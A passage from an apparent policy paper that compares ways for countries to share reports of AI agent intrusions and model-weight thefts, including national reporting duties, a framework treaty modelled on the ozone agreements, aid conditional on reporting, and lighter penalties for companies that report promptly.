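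| Framework treaty with later protocols | At first, only general duties such as naming contacts | Joining each stricter protocol | The stricter protocols may never come |
| Help conditional on reporting | Members report in order to receive help | Joining the program | Little influence over states that need no help |
| Protection for prompt reports | A deadline, with lighter penalties for companies that meet it | Reports of events the law does not cover | Careless companies may escape consequences |

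**National duties with voluntary exchange** are the quickest to set up, because each country can act alone. In the first model, they raise the share of incidents that companies report but do not change onward notification. A simple improvement that needs no treaty is a national law requiring the country's regulator to warn any foreign government whose systems an agent has entered, with exceptions for active police operations and unpatched flaws. If New York's new office had such a duty, and its law covered the intrusion, Australia would not depend on the office's discretion for a warning.

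A framework treaty starts with cooperation and adds stricter duties later. The ozone agreements are the usual model. The 1985 Vienna Convention required little more than joint research and sharing information, according to each country's means. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required members to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to stop using them altogether. The same approach took longer with European air pollution, where the first protocol to limit emissions came six years after the 1979 convention.

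An AI framework treaty could begin with contact desks, a common message format and a yearly exercise. A later protocol could require states to notify each other of break-ins and thefts of model weights. The treaty should set a date for negotiating the protocol, because six years would be far too long to wait. Downs and colleagues would expect the second step to be much harder than the first, because states would have to reveal what they would prefer to hide. They suggest that a smaller group may be able to set and enforce stricter rules. For AI, a dozen willing states might adopt the protocol while the United States and China remain in the looser framework and keep their own channel.

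**Conditional help** suits countries that would report if they could. In return for sharing what they know, members might get emergency access to analysts, tools for reading agents' logs and tests from an AI security institute. Vaccine supplies seem to have encouraged countries in Africa to report meningitis. The condition should ask only that a country send what it knows, because a program that cuts off countries for late or incomplete reports may be penalizing them for the staff shortages it exists to fix. The condition should apply to training and equipment, but no donor should withhold urgent help during an incident, since an agent that stays active in one country can go on to attack another.

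**Protection for prompt reports**, which Australia plans to offer in some form, makes disclosure less risky for companies under the second model. It needs a legal duty alongside it, because it works only if companies would otherwise face a penalty. A company should get lighter treatment only if it also warns the victim, preserves its logs and corrects its mistakes. The protection should not cover deliberate misconduct or stop the victim from claiming compensation, and a regulator must still be able to order repairs.

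These designs fit together fairly well. Without waiting for a treaty, a government could create a national reporting duty with protection for prompt reports, require its regulator to warn foreign victims, and offer help to countries that agree to do the same. Joint exercises would then show what to do next. If a foreign CSIRT gets a warning but cannot act on it, additional funding should go to training and staff. If the CSIRT is ready but the developer or its government withholds the information, more training won't help, and the participants should work on a binding rule.
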